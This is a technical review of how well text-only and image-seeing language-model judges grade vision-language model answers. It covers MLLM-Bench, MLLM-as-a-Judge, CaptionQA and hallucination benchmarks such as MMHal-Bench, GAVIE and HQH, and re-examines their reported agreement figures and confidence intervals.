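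RefoMB is less exposed to this problem, but its rule is strict, so each remaining gap does more harm. In the photograph of the crossing, a pole has "a sign or sticker" whose wording the description omits, and the child's bag has a cartoon that the description doesn't identify. If a model correctly read the sign or named the cartoon, the judge should, under the prompt's rule, count that detail as a hallucination because it isn't in the description.

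## MLLM-Bench and MLLM-as-a-Judge: the same answers graded from different information

VisIT-Bench and RefoMB give the judge different text, but they also differ in their questions, tested models and human raters, so comparing their results can't show how much that text matters. *MLLM-Bench* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2023) kept 252 pairs of answers and their human ratings the same and changed only what the judge received.

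### Boxes, captions or the image

MLLM-Bench has 420 questions, ten for each of 42 abilities ranging from recognizing food to writing code for a game shown in an image. For the experiment, Ge and colleagues took two questions per ability, 84 in all, with answers from Qwen-VL-Chat, InstructBLIP and BLIP-2. They paired each answer with one from the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. Four undergraduates looked at the image and either chose the better answer or marked the pair as undecidable. Their majority vote became the human verdict.

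Text-only GPT-4 judged the same pairs from three kinds of annotation:

- **Boxes:** the ten objects that Detic, an object detector, was most confident about, each with its name, corner coordinates and confidence score.
- **Caption:** a description by GPT-4V, which had to be as detailed as possible. GPT-4V did not see the question or the answers when it wrote this.
- **Boxes and caption:** both of these in one prompt.

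GPT-4V also judged the pairs, using the image itself. Each judge worked once without criteria and once with one to three criteria that a volunteer wrote for each question. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human majority.

| What the judge received | Without criteria | With criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 75.37% (101 of 134) | 81.20% (108 of 133) |
| Caption | 81.15% (155 of 191) | 80.53% (153 of 190) |
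| Boxes and caption | 83.00% (166 of 200) | 83.16% (163 of 196) |
| Image | 82.80% (154 of 186) | 88.02% (147 of 167) |

At face value, a caption helps the judge more than boxes do, and the two together help as much as the image when the judge has no criteria. Criteria add more than five points for the boxes-only judge and for GPT-4V, but nothing for the caption judge.

It makes sense that boxes add a little to a caption. One MLLM-Bench question asks for the coordinates of the end of a spoon, which a caption is unlikely to include. Another asks what kind of mushroom is pictured and whether it is edible. A box labeled "mushroom" doesn't help with that, but a caption could at least describe the cap and stem.

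### Gaps within the sampling error

With so few pairs, most of these gaps could be due to chance. The standard errors of the eight figures range from 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points, and the standard error of each gap combines those of the two figures being compared.

| Comparison | Gap in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Caption against boxes, no criteria | 5.8 | −3 to 15 |
| Boxes and caption against boxes, no criteria | 7.6 | −1 to 17 |
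| Boxes, with criteria against without | 5.8 | −4 to 16 |
| Image, with criteria against without | 5.2 | −2 to 13 |
| Image against caption, both with criteria | 7.5 | 0 to 15 |
| Image with criteria against boxes without | 12.7 | 4 to 21 |

Only the last gap clearly exceeds the sampling error. GPT-4V without criteria and the judge with boxes and caption nearly tied, but either could be more than seven points better than the other. A pair-by-pair comparison might be more precise because all the judges graded the same answers, but Ge and colleagues published only totals. The real errors are somewhat larger than these estimates because three pairs share each question.

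### Pairs without a verdict

The percentages also exclude pairs on which a judge reached no verdict. Ge and colleagues count only "valid" evaluations, presumably those in which both the judge and the human majority picked an answer. The human verdicts were the same for every judge, so at least 200 pairs must have had a clear human winner, but the boxes-only judge picked an answer in only 134 of them.

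Counting matches instead of percentages gives a different result. On the same pairs, the boxes-only judge agreed with the human choice 101 times, the caption judge 155 times and the judge with both annotations 166 times. This difference is far too large to be chance, and it is the experiment's best evidence that a detailed caption is more useful than a detector's boxes, mainly because the caption lets the judge reach a decision more often.

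By the same count, criteria did not help GPT-4V. With them, it gave 19 fewer verdicts, as wrong ones fell from 32 to 20 and matching ones from 154 to 147. Abstaining may be correct, because the prompt allows it when both answers contain considerable factual errors, and criteria make such errors easier to notice. Still, GPT-4V reached 88.02% agreement by being more selective as well as more accurate.

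The appendix of *MLLM-Bench* casts further doubt on that figure. It reports that GPT-4V with criteria agreed with individual raters 73% to 80% of the time, based on 185 to 201 verdicts per rater, while the main results report 77% to 87%. The two tables match for all the other judges, so Ge and colleagues probably either ran GPT-4V with criteria twice or filtered its verdicts in two ways. In the appendix, GPT-4V agreed less with all four raters when it had criteria than when it had none.

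### Many pairs with an obvious winner

Two of the three tested models were much weaker than LLaVA-1.5. On the full benchmark, GPT-4V preferred LLaVA-1.5 to BLIP-2 in 348 of the 359 comparisons it decided. Across all three models, it preferred LLaVA-1.5 in 727 of 956 such comparisons, so a judge that always chose LLaVA-1.5 would have agreed with GPT-4V in 76% of them.

Ge and colleagues don't report how the human votes split. If the split was about as lopsided, the boxes-only judge's 75% is no better than this simple rule, and the other judges beat the rule by only 5 to 12 points. BLIP-2 tends to answer in a phrase, which would also have made it easy to recognize as the weaker model from the answers alone.

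The human raters agreed with one another on 80% to 88% of the pairs that both had decided. The judge given boxes and a caption but no criteria agreed with individual raters on 75% to 84%. This left little room for a better judge to show an advantage, so the experiment can't rule out that seeing the image matters more when the two models are close.

### Criteria as another annotation

People who had seen the images wrote the criteria, so many of the criteria also describe what the images show, which gives the judge that information. For the mushroom, they give the species, *Galerina marginata*, and require the answer to warn that it is not edible. For a photograph of a woman standing between two basketball players, they give the acceptable range for her height as 165 to 175 centimeters. Other criteria are closer to instructions, such as checking whether an answer accounts for submerged paths.

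A text-only judge given the criteria thus has information similar to the human-written answer in MMHal-Bench. This could explain why the criteria raised agreement for the boxes-only judge, which otherwise had only the names and positions of ten objects. It is less clear why they did not raise agreement for the caption judge. GPT-4V's captions may already have covered most of the same facts, though probably not all, and the results are too imprecise to rule out a benefit of several points.

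Criteria, like a reference answer, can't cover everything an answer might mention. An answer that names the mushroom correctly but invents an insect on its cap still meets every criterion.

### Annotations made by machines

The experiment's main limit is that neither the boxes nor the captions came from people. Detic supplied at most ten objects and could mislabel them. The result for boxes therefore doesn't show how well a judge would do with annotations from COCO or Visual Genome.

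GPT-4V wrote the captions and also served as the image-seeing judge, so if it misread a sign, the mistake could affect both that judge and the one reading captions. Comparing the two judges mainly measures what is lost when a model describes an image before it knows the question. It doesn't test the argument for RefoMB's text-only judge, which was that a careful person's description is better than GPT-4V's own view of the image.

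### A description compared with no information

*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes a judge that receives neither the image nor an annotation, which MLLM-Bench lacks. Six vision-language models answered questions from 14 datasets, which include photographs, charts, math problems and web pages. Six of the paper's authors rated the answers.

The judges scored single answers from 1 to 5, chose the better of two answers or declared a tie, and ranked several answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4V do all three tasks with the images. They then repeated the tasks without images on a sample of 612 single answers, 425 pairs and 110 rankings, once with a detailed description of the image and once with no information about it.

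| What GPT-4V received | Correlation with human scores | Accuracy on pairs, with ties | Accuracy on pairs, without ties | Distance from human ranking (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.490 | 0.636 | 0.773 | 0.361 |
| Description | 0.435 | 0.544 | 0.878 | 0.400 |
| Neither | 0.299 | 0.491 | 0.868 | 0.394 |

The paper is inconsistent about which models wrote the descriptions. It names GPT-4V when explaining the method, but LLaMA-2, Mixtral and GPT-3.5 in the results section. Those three models can't process images, so GPT-4V must have written the descriptions.

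Chen and colleagues point out that, on pairs without ties, judges did better with a description of the image than with the image itself. This is weak evidence that a detailed description can be better than seeing the image, because GPT-4V reached 0.868 with no information about the image (last row of the table). Adding the description raised that by only 0.010, less than the standard error, so the description does not explain why the judge did better than it had with images.

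A difference in which pairs were counted is a more likely cause. Without any visual information, accuracy rises from 0.491 to 0.868 when ties are excluded. If Chen and colleagues removed only the pairs that people called ties, people must have called at least 43% of the pairs ties. If they also removed pairs that the judge called ties, a judge that called the difficult pairs ties would be tested only on the easy ones. The judge with access to the images also graded a much larger set of more than 8,000 pairs.

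Judging from the image gave better results than judging from the description on the other three measures. The lead may be larger than the table shows, because the sample counts appear to describe the benchmark's original ten datasets, before the team added four more. On those ten, GPT-4V with images had an average correlation of 0.557 with human scores, which would increase its lead over the description from 0.055 to 0.12. Its accuracy on pairs without ties was 0.806, which would reduce the description's apparent advantage on that measure from 0.105 to 0.072.

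The description does seem to help with scoring single answers, where it raised the correlation from 0.299 to 0.435. With about 600 answers in each condition, sampling error would not usually produce an increase that large. A judge also needs facts about the image most when scoring a single answer, because it has no second answer for comparison.

But weaker judges did worse when they received a description. The correlation fell from 0.126 to 0.060 for LLaMA-2, from 0.151 to 0.054 for Mixtral and from 0.223 to 0.154 for GPT-3.5. Mixtral's accuracy on pairs without ties also fell, from 0.731 to 0.543. A long description may have distracted these models from the answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that language models can judge answers about images if they have comprehensive descriptions, but their evidence comes almost entirely from GPT-4V.

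### Why judges do well without the image

A later analysis of the same benchmark, *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), helps explain these results. It first corrected errors in the benchmark's human labels, then tested several vision-language judges with and without the images. GPT-4o chose the answer people preferred in 66.5% of pairs with the image and 65.5% without it. On VL-RewardBench, a collection of harder comparisons, seeing the image raised its score by 3.2 points.

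Zou and colleagues found that the judges tended to choose the more informative answer, meaning the one with more explanations, facts or examples. They used GPT-4o, without showing it the image, to identify the more informative answer. When people preferred that answer, GPT-4o as a judge agreed with them 85.3% of the time. When people preferred the less informative one, usually because the other contained an error, it agreed only 26.3% of the time.

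People preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the pairs. A judge that always chose that answer would score 68% without seeing the image, slightly better than GPT-4o with the image. The judges' bias toward more informative answers was distinct from a preference for long ones and remained substantial when the two answers had similar lengths. It grew by up to 18.6 points when the judges had no image.

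High agreement on such data is therefore weak evidence that an annotation contains what the judge needs. The same is true of MLLM-Bench, where the weaker models often gave short answers. An annotation matters most when the fuller answer is wrong, and an average over all pairs includes too few of those cases to show how well the annotation works.

### What a caption loses

In *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used factual questions instead of grading to measure how much of an image a caption preserves. They assembled 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images, about 50 per image, and removed those that a language model could answer without the image. A vision-language model describes each image without being given the questions, and a text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, then answers them from the description. The loss is the difference between the text-only model's accuracy and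 the vision-language model's accuracy when it answers from the image.

| Model that wrote the captions | Loss on natural images | Documents | Shopping pages | Robotics and similar scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.0 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.4 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 29.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 34.1 | 28.7 | 25.0 | 41.8 |

GPT-5 answered about 98% of the questions correctly from the images, so hard questions do not explain its average loss of about nine points. Some of the loss may come from Qwen2.5-72B misreading captions that contain the answer. Even so, the table suggests that a caption from a strong 2025 model leaves out roughly one in ten of the details someone might ask about. GPT-4V, which wrote the captions for MLLM-Bench and MLLM-as-a-Judge two years earlier, is not in the table but probably left out more.

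These questions deliberately cover many small details, so the loss on a benchmark question about the main subject of a photograph should be smaller. But answers in such benchmarks often go beyond the main subject, and the judge then has to check the kind of detail that CaptionQA tests. With GPT-5's captions, the loss was almost three times as large for robotics scenes as for shopping pages, so a text-only judge would be more reliable on some parts of a mixed benchmark than on others.

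Replacing very short captions, which averaged 21 words, with ordinary detailed ones of 317 words raised the CaptionQA score by 33.8 points, but another 154 words added only 0.35. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.5 with very short captions and 90.1 with very long ones. The score gives partial credit when the reader responds that the caption doesn't contain the answer, so the very short captions contained the answers to fewer questions than 54.5 suggests.

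The five COCO captions of the luggage photograph come to a few dozen words, much closer in length to the short captions than to the detailed ones. Five different people wrote them and may have noticed different things, but the captions mostly repeat the same few facts. RefoMB's 706-word descriptions are far longer. People corrected and extended them, so CaptionQA doesn't show that their extra words are wasted.

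Telling a model what to cover did not help. GPT-5's score fell from 90.3 to 83.2 when Yang and colleagues listed the kinds of information the questions would concern. The models tended to address each item on the list briefly instead of describing the picture.

### Recent comparisons of text and image

In 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) repeated the comparison between descriptions and images with newer models. *Multimodal evaluators*, its post on the work, reports that a judge given the image agreed more closely with human scores than the same kind of judge given a machine-written description, whether long or short. The post gives no figures and announces AWS's own image-based judging tools, so it is only modest evidence that judges agree better with humans when they have the image.

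AWS also found that using image descriptions saved little time or money, because a model first has to write them. This applies to a company checking a stream of new images, but a fixed benchmark can reuse its descriptions.

The judge may not penalize an error as people would, even when the annotation reveals it. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people and language models rated image descriptions containing deliberate mistakes, both with and without the image. People considered mistakes about the color or type of clothing more serious when they could see the image. People considered both gender and color mistakes serious, whereas most of the language models treated gender mistakes as serious but were lenient about color mistakes, a difference in standards that better annotations would not correct.

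### Text written to fit the answers

Zou and colleagues also tested whether extra text helps a judge that already has the image. In one condition, the judge first wrote a caption. This changed agreement with people by less than two points in either direction for all eight judges on both benchmarks. In another, the judge first answered the question itself and used that answer as a reference. GPT-4o's agreement on the MLLM-as-a-Judge data fell from 66.5% to 65.1% in this condition.

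Judges given a caption accepted false details that it didn't mention, while judges given a reference answer rejected true details that it left out. In one example, a judge rejected an answer for correctly stating where a sign was, because the reference didn't mention the sign. The reference raised GPT-4o's agreement from 26.3% to 31.8% in cases that required rejecting an informative but wrong answer, but lowered it from 85.3% to 80.7% in the other cases.

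A third method, BIRCH, worked much better. The judge compares each candidate answer with the image, corrects or removes the claims that the image doesn't support, and merges the corrected answers into one text. It then grades the original answers against that text. GPT-4o's agreement rose to 75.8%, and from 26.3% to 45.3% in cases where the more informative answer was wrong.

The improvement probably comes from BIRCH's text covering every detail in the two answers, whereas a caption or reference answer is written before anyone knows what the tested models will mention. This is hard to reproduce for a text-only judge, because someone who can see the image would have to correct every new answer first, and that person would already have done most of the grading.

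## An independent test of MMHal-Bench and GAVIE

Much of the evidence that these judges agree with human raters comes from the teams that built the benchmarks. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Quality of Hallucination Benchmarks for Large Vision-Language Models*, independently tested MMHal-Bench and GAVIE, alongside four benchmarks that use yes/no questions or captions. In February 2026 they revised the paper under the title *Measuring the Measurers*, with GPT-4o as the judge. They ran nine open vision-language models in 20 checkpoints (saved versions that differ in size or training).

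### Four measures from psychological testing

Psychologists check whether a questionnaire gives the same result twice and whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. Yan and colleagues turned these two checks into four measures.

- **Repeat-test reliability:** they run the whole benchmark twice with different random seeds and calculate the Pearson correlation between the two sets of model scores.
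- **Reworded-test reliability:** they do the same with an equivalent version of the questions. Open questions and caption requests get a synonymous wording, while yes/no questions become negative, so that the correct answer flips.
- **Share of valid items:** they check how many questions are clear and have a correct reference answer or annotation.
- **Correlation with human ratings:** a person looks at the image and decides whether each answer contains a hallucination. The measure is the Pearson correlation between the benchmark's scores for the models and the human results.

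All but the third are system-level correlations, so they don't show how often the judge is right about a single answer.

The human ratings cover a random sample of 100 items per benchmark, except for MMHal-Bench, where they presumably cover all 96. In the 2024 version, one specialist in natural language processing rated every model's answers, taking about three hours per benchmark. That is a little over five seconds for each of roughly 2,000 answers, so the human ratings also contain mistakes, particularly on long answers.

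### Stable scores, weaker agreement with people

The table lists MMHal-Bench and GAVIE with the other benchmarks. AMBER has a yes/no part and a captioning part. HallusionBench consists of yes/no questions written by experts, and OpenCHAIR extends the CHAIR method of finding invented objects to a wider vocabulary. The correlations in the first five rows are from the 2024 version, and those in the last two are from the revision.

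| Benchmark | Format | Repeat test | Reworded test | Valid items | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Yes/no | 0.9996 | 0.3563 | Under 0.90 | 0.9634 |
| AMBER | Yes/no | 0.9986 | 0.3636 | Under 0.90 | 0.9321 |
| HallusionBench | Yes/no | 0.9902 | 0.5092 | – | 0.9221 |
| AMBER | Captions | 0.9378 | 0.5333 | – | 0.8774 |
| OpenCHAIR | Captions | 0.9896 | 0.5510 | – | 0.6818 |
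| MMHal-Bench | Open questions | 0.8829 | 0.8833 | 0.79 | 0.7518 |
| GAVIE | Open questions | 0.9091 | 0.9136 | 0.88 | 0.7938 |

MMHal-Bench and GAVIE, the two benchmarks with text-only judges, look much better than the others on the reworded test. Rewording the questions changed the scores on both no more than rerunning the test did.

The comparison is uneven, though, because negating a question changes it much more than substituting a synonym does. A 13-billion-parameter version of InstructBLIP answered "yes" to 35% of POPE's original questions, which was almost exactly the correct share. After the negation, "yes" was correct for about 65% of them, but the model said it only 4% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 80% to 36%. This is a weakness in the model, and it makes POPE's scores depend on phrasing, but nobody tested MMHal-Bench with such a severe change. The captioning benchmarks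 had a different problem, because synonymous requests could produce responses of very different lengths. Another version of InstructBLIP wrote 105 words for AMBER's original request and 10 for a synonymous one, and the share of invented objects dropped from 15.1% to 3.7%.

The order is nearly reversed for agreement with human raters. The yes/no benchmarks follow human ratings closely even though their scoring ignores everything after the first word. In one POPE example, a model correctly answers that there is a backpack but adds that it is on the ground beside a truck. The answer counts as correct, although a woman is wearing the backpack and there is no truck. Such errors evidently don't change the ranking of models much.

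### GAVIE's top five, twice

A correlation of 0.91 between two runs sounds high, but it allows a lot of movement among models with similar scores. These are GAVIE's five best models in the original test and in the repeat:

| Rank | Original test | Score | Repeat | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 5.719 | LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion | 5.894 |
| 2 | InternLM-XComposer | 5.596 | InstructBLIP, 13 billion | 5.790 |
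| 3 | LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion | 5.550 | Otter | 5.541 |
| 4 | InstructBLIP, 7 billion | 5.457 | Shikra | 5.516 |
| 5 | Qwen-VL | 5.441 | InstructBLIP, 7 billion | 5.450 |

The same model ranks first in both lists, but only two models appear in both. The larger InstructBLIP missed the top five in the original test, so it scored at most 5.441 there and gained at least 0.35 points in the second run. The top five models in the original test were within 0.28 points of one another.

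Random noise alone shouldn't do this on 1,000 items. Even with the largest standard deviation that Fuxiao Liu and colleagues report, noise would rarely move two averages more than about 0.2 apart. Either the test used fewer items, or the errors were correlated, for instance because a model answered in a different style under a different seed.

Yan and colleagues attribute the instability of the open-question benchmarks mainly to GPT, which may give similar answers different scores. Their design can't separate this from variation in the tested models, because each repeat generates new answers as well as new scores. When the LLaVA team separated the two on LLaVA-Bench, the judge accounted for only about 2% of the variation. AMBER's captioning part, which doesn't use a language model as judge, also fell to 0.94 on the repeat test. I expect the tested models cause a good part of the instability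 on GAVIE, but nobody seems to have run a similar experiment there.

### How precise the human correlations are

The correlations of 0.75 and 0.79 rest on few models. A standard way to get a confidence interval is to convert r with

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)],

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models, and then convert the ends of the interval back. If all 20 checkpoints went into the calculation, the standard error is 1/√17, or 0.24. The 95% confidence interval is then roughly 0.46 to 0.90 for MMHal-Bench and 0.54 to 0.91 for GAVIE. In the 2024 version, one checkpoint has no score on either benchmark, but using 19 barely changes the result.

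The gap between the two benchmarks is therefore not evidence of a real difference. The true intervals are also wider, because several checkpoints are versions of the same model and tend to make the same mistakes. At the extreme, if all versions of each model behaved identically, there would be only nine independent models, and MMHal-Bench's interval would run from 0.18 to 0.94.

For GAVIE, the figure is noticeably lower than the near-perfect rank correlations with its own three experts, which covered only six models.

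### How 94% and 0.75 can both be right

Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 and people agreed on 94% of MMHal-Bench answers, which seems hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.75. The two checks differ in several ways:

| | 94% agreement | Correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Single answers | Whole models |
| Tested models | LLaVA and IDEFICS | 20 other checkpoints |
| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
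| What the human decided | Whether the answer contains a hallucination | The same |
| What the judge supplied | A yes/no verdict | An average rating from 0 to 6 |

The last row probably matters most. The human raters considered only hallucination, whereas MMHal-Bench's average rating is informativeness plus three times the share of answers without a hallucination.

A rough calculation shows how much informativeness could lower the correlation. Suppose the judge's yes/no verdicts are perfect, and informativeness varies between models independently of hallucination. If σₕ is the standard deviation of the models' hallucination rates and σₖ that of their informativeness, the correlation with human ratings is

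r = 3σₕ / √(9σₕ² + σₖ²).

On Yan and colleagues' own benchmark, the hallucination rates of 19 of these checkpoints have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. If the spread were the same on MMHal-Bench, a σₖ of 0.34, or about a third of one level of informativeness, would be enough to lower r to 0.75. A σₖ of that size is plausible for a group whose answers range from BLIP-2's short phrases to LLaVA-1.5's full sentences.

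Errors in the yes/no verdicts probably wouldn't explain the shortfall in correlation if they occurred at the original rate. A judge that was wrong on 6% of each model's answers could shift a model's hallucination rate by at most 6 points. Shifts of that size, if unrelated to the true rates, would still leave a correlation of about 0.91. So if GPT-4o was as accurate on the 20 checkpoints as GPT-4 was on the original two models, most of the shortfall must come from the rating scale. But it is quite possible that GPT-4o was less accurate on these checkpoints, since the original check covered only two models.

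### Three possible causes

Yan and colleagues think the correlations are weak mainly because grading the degree of hallucination is too difficult for current language models. Flawed items and missing annotations could also be responsible.

A share of 0.79 means that about 20 of MMHal-Bench's 96 questions are flawed. The paper gives two examples of flawed questions, which the researchers removed from their own benchmark. One asks what "the man" is doing in a picture of two men. The other asks for the text on a sticker and has the reference answer "ASAP", although the sticker reads "ASCAP". A judge that relies on this reference will reject a correct answer that a person looking at the image would accept.

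But flawed items don't necessarily distort a ranking. If a wrong reference lowers every model's score by about the same amount, the order doesn't change. More than 10% of POPE's items are invalid, close to GAVIE's 12%, yet POPE's correlation with human ratings was 0.96.

Missing annotation is harder to assess because none of the four measures captures it for open questions. An item counts as valid if its question is clear and its reference is correct, even if the annotation omits most of what a model might mention. The question about four people, where GPT-4 penalized a correct description of them, would count as valid.

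The paper's two examples of judging errors, however, are cases where the text was sufficient. In MMHal-Bench's question about the larger electronic device, the reference compares an iPod touch with an iPod nano. A model answered that the iPod was larger than the iPhone, and the judge gave it a 5, missing the hallucination. The GAVIE example asks which dark blue object has an NYPD logo. The model's answer was a jacket with an "NYPT" logo, and it received 10 for both accuracy and relevancy, although the question itself contains the correct letters. (The object was a hoodie.)

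These examples suggest that the judge is at fault, but not that grading is the difficulty. In both, the judge failed to detect any hallucination, which is a yes/no error. Inconsistent grading can't explain much either. If a benchmark's repeat-test reliability is 0.88, random variation limits its correlation with a perfect standard to about √0.88, or 0.94, which is well above 0.75.

A metric can also correlate poorly with human ratings because it measures something different, even if the judge grades well. OpenCHAIR has the lowest human correlation in the table, which Yan and colleagues attribute to the metric counting only invented objects, while people also notice wrong colors, actions and positions. Graded scores can differ from human ratings for the same reason. GAVIE might give 7 to an answer with one small mistake and 1 to an answer that is entirely false, and both grades could be fair,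 but the human rater records one hallucination in each case.

Yan and colleagues could have separated these explanations for MMHal-Bench by converting the existing ratings into a hallucination rate (the share below 3) and correlating it with the human results. A correlation of 0.9 or more would mean the problem was in the scale, while one still near 0.75 would mean it was in the judge's verdicts or the annotations. Yan and colleagues report only the correlation for the average rating, although researchers routinely calculate both the average and the hallucination rate. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026), for example, reports both from the same judgments. Its scoring program also gives a 0 to any judge output without a single valid rating, so a formatting failure by the judge counts as a hallucination by the tested model.

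### HQH: a verified answer and a count of extra claims

Yan and colleagues built a new benchmark, HQH (High-Quality Hallucination Benchmark), rather than isolating the cause. It has 4,000 open questions about images, 500 on each of eight subjects, such as color, counting, action and text in the image. The images come from Visual Genome, the source of GAVIE's region captions. A language model wrote candidate questions and answers from the annotations, and people compared them with the images and removed the bad ones.

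The judge is again text-only, but it no longer assigns a grade. It decides whether the model's main answer means the same as the verified reference, and then counts any additional claims that contradict the image information. From these decisions come three figures:

- the main hallucination rate, which is the share of answers whose main point doesn't match the reference
- the average number of extra false claims per answer
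- the overall hallucination rate, which is the share of answers with a wrong main point, at least one extra false claim, or both.

On MMHal-Bench, a model could earn a 3 just by answering that it couldn't tell. HQH's formula counts that answer as a hallucination because it doesn't match the reference, so HQH's main rate is closer to an ordinary error rate than its name suggests.

Counting the extra claims separately can change how models rank. GLM-4V-9B gets the main point wrong less often than Qwen-VL (32.1% against 40.1%), but it adds an average of 0.44 false claims per answer, compared with 0.04, and its overall rate is slightly worse (42.2% against 40.3%). When the prompt included a marker calling for a short answer, Shikra's extra false claims fell from 0.33 to 0.03 per answer and its overall rate fell from 63.4% to 49.6%.

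HQH's correlation with human ratings is 0.9556. If we again assume 20 checkpoints, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.89 to 0.98. This barely overlaps with the intervals for MMHal-Bench and GAVIE, so the improvement is probably real.

It is less clear what produced it. HQH changed the scale, the references, the annotations and the questions all at once. It is also far longer than MMHal-Bench, and length alone makes a test more stable. The Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing predicts the reliability of a test that is k times as long:

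rₖ = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

The 2024 version of HQH had 1,600 questions and a repeat-test reliability of 0.996. Extending MMHal-Bench to 1,600 similar questions would raise its reliability from 0.883 to about 0.992, so length could explain almost all of HQH's advantage over it. GAVIE already has 1,000 questions, and extending it to 1,600 would raise its reliability only to 0.94, so HQH's simpler task for the judge better explains its advantage over GAVIE.

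### What HQH says about text-only judging

The result is good evidence that a judge can rank models almost as a person would without seeing the image. The conditions were favorable, though, because each question has a short answer that someone has checked against the picture, and the judge doesn't need the image to decide whether "standing" matches "walking".

Missing annotation could still cause errors in counting the extra claims, and the correlation of 0.9556 is little evidence of how well the judge counts them. Across the 19 checkpoints with published results, the main hallucination rate alone has a correlation of about 0.98 with the overall rate, so the judge could count extra claims quite badly without much effect on the ranking.

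One of the paper's sample verdicts suggests that this is a real risk. The question is what some horses are doing, and the reference answer is "Walking." The tested model wrote that they were standing in a field, with a tree and some buildings in the background. The judge's prompt, which dates from the first version of HQH, warns that the image information may be incomplete and defines a hallucination as a claim that contradicts that information. The judge correctly answered "with hallucination", but its reason was that the image details don't support the buildings. The printed captions don't rule out buildings, so the same reasoning would have rejected real buildings that no annotator had captioned.

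The sample prompts also repeat an error from GAVIE. Every bounding box in them is exactly square, including those for a running dog and a patch of grass. The mistake in GAVIE's printed prompt therefore probably affected more than one photograph, and HQH may have inherited it through shared data or code.

Yan and colleagues chose a text-only judge because an earlier study had found that language models with detailed descriptions can outperform judges that see the image. This appears to be the finding from *MLLM-as-a-Judge* about pairs without ties, which is weak evidence for the claim. They don't report GPT-4o's performance on HQH with the images, so the benchmark shows that text can be enough, but not that it is better.

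The same team also designed the four measures, supplied the human standard and built HQH, the benchmark that did best. This can matter even if the ratings are unbiased. The team's human raters gave yes/no judgments about hallucination, the format used by HQH's metric but not by MMHal-Bench's or GAVIE's. The team also removed flawed questions from HQH by hand before measuring it, but tested the other two benchmarks as published.

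The human comparison also didn't check the judge's verdicts on GPT-4o, because the 20 checkpoints behind the validity figures were all open models. The choice of judge matters most for GPT-4o, which is itself the judge. It has the lowest overall hallucination rate on HQH, 37.0%, ahead of LLaVA-OneVision at 38.9%. With 4,000 questions, the standard error of that gap is about 1.1 points, so the lead could be chance even if GPT-4o has no preference for its own answers.

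## What happened to the scores when the judge model was replaced

Sun and colleagues used gpt-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, as the judge for MMHal-Bench. OpenAI has deprecated that version, so anyone testing a new model has to use a different judge from the original one.

*Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (2024) used GPT-4 and then GPT-4 Turbo to grade the same answers on MT-Bench, a benchmark of text-only conversations. The average score fell from 3.36 to 2.48 on a scale of 0 to 10, a drop of 26%. The paper warns that all existing scores assigned by GPT-4 would become obsolete if OpenAI changed or withdrew the model.

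### Grading the baseline again

*SHIELD* presents a method that reduces hallucinations in an existing vision-language model without retraining it. The paper replaced the deprecated MMHal-Bench judge with the "latest version of GPT-4" and used it to grade the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with and without the method. The method raised the average rating from 2.21 to 2.65 and lowered the hallucination rate from 70% to 61%.

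The same judge gave both scores, so they can be compared fairly with each other, but not with the original scores. By the formula for the average rating, the lower hallucination rate accounts for 0.27 of the 0.44-point gain, and more informative answers account for the rest. Half of the gain came from the twelve questions about the environment, whose average rating rose from 2.17 to 3.92, while the ratings for object attributes and adversarial objects fell slightly.

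The paper doesn't name the GPT-4 version, so other researchers can't repeat the grading exactly. *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward* (2024) criticizes many earlier studies for not specifying which version of ChatGPT they used. It compared three versions as judges of answers about videos. The absolute scores varied significantly, but the ranking of the models being judged was fairly stable.

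### One model, several scores

Several teams have run the same models on MMHal-Bench with different judges. These are the results without any added method:

| Model (7 billion parameters) | Judge | Average rating | Hallucination rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | gpt-4-0314, text only | – | 58% | Sun and colleagues |
| InstructBLIP | gpt-4.1-mini, text only | 2.34 | 55% | *ReWEIGH the Evidence* |
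| LLaVA-1.5 | Newer GPT-4, version not given | 2.21 | 70% | *SHIELD* |
| LLaVA-1.5 | gpt-4.1-mini, text only | 2.76 | 51% | *ReWEIGH the Evidence* |
| LLaVA-1.6 | GPT-4, text only | 2.95 | – | Amirloo and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.6 | GPT-4o, with the image | 2.75 | – | Amirloo and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.6 | gpt-4.1-mini, text only | 3.84 | 31% | *ReWEIGH the Evidence* |

The two scores for LLaVA-1.5 differ by 0.55, which is more than SHIELD's whole improvement. The implied informativeness is about 1.3 under both judges, so the gap comes entirely from the yes/no verdicts on hallucination. One judge flagged hallucinations in about 67 of the 96 answers and the other in 49.

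But the two papers also generated the answers differently. In SHIELD, the model chose its words partly at random, whereas in ReWEIGH it always chose the most probable next word. AMBER, which measures hallucination without a language model as judge, can serve as a check. SHIELD reports an AMBER hallucination rate of 29% for LLaVA-1.5 and ReWEIGH reports 19%, so the answers themselves probably differed too.

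LLaVA-1.6 has the largest gap, with scores from two text-only judges that differ by 0.89 points. The two teams may have used versions of LLaVA-1.6 built on different language models, which would explain some of the gap. InstructBLIP's hallucination rate hardly changed between the 2023 judge and the 2026 one.

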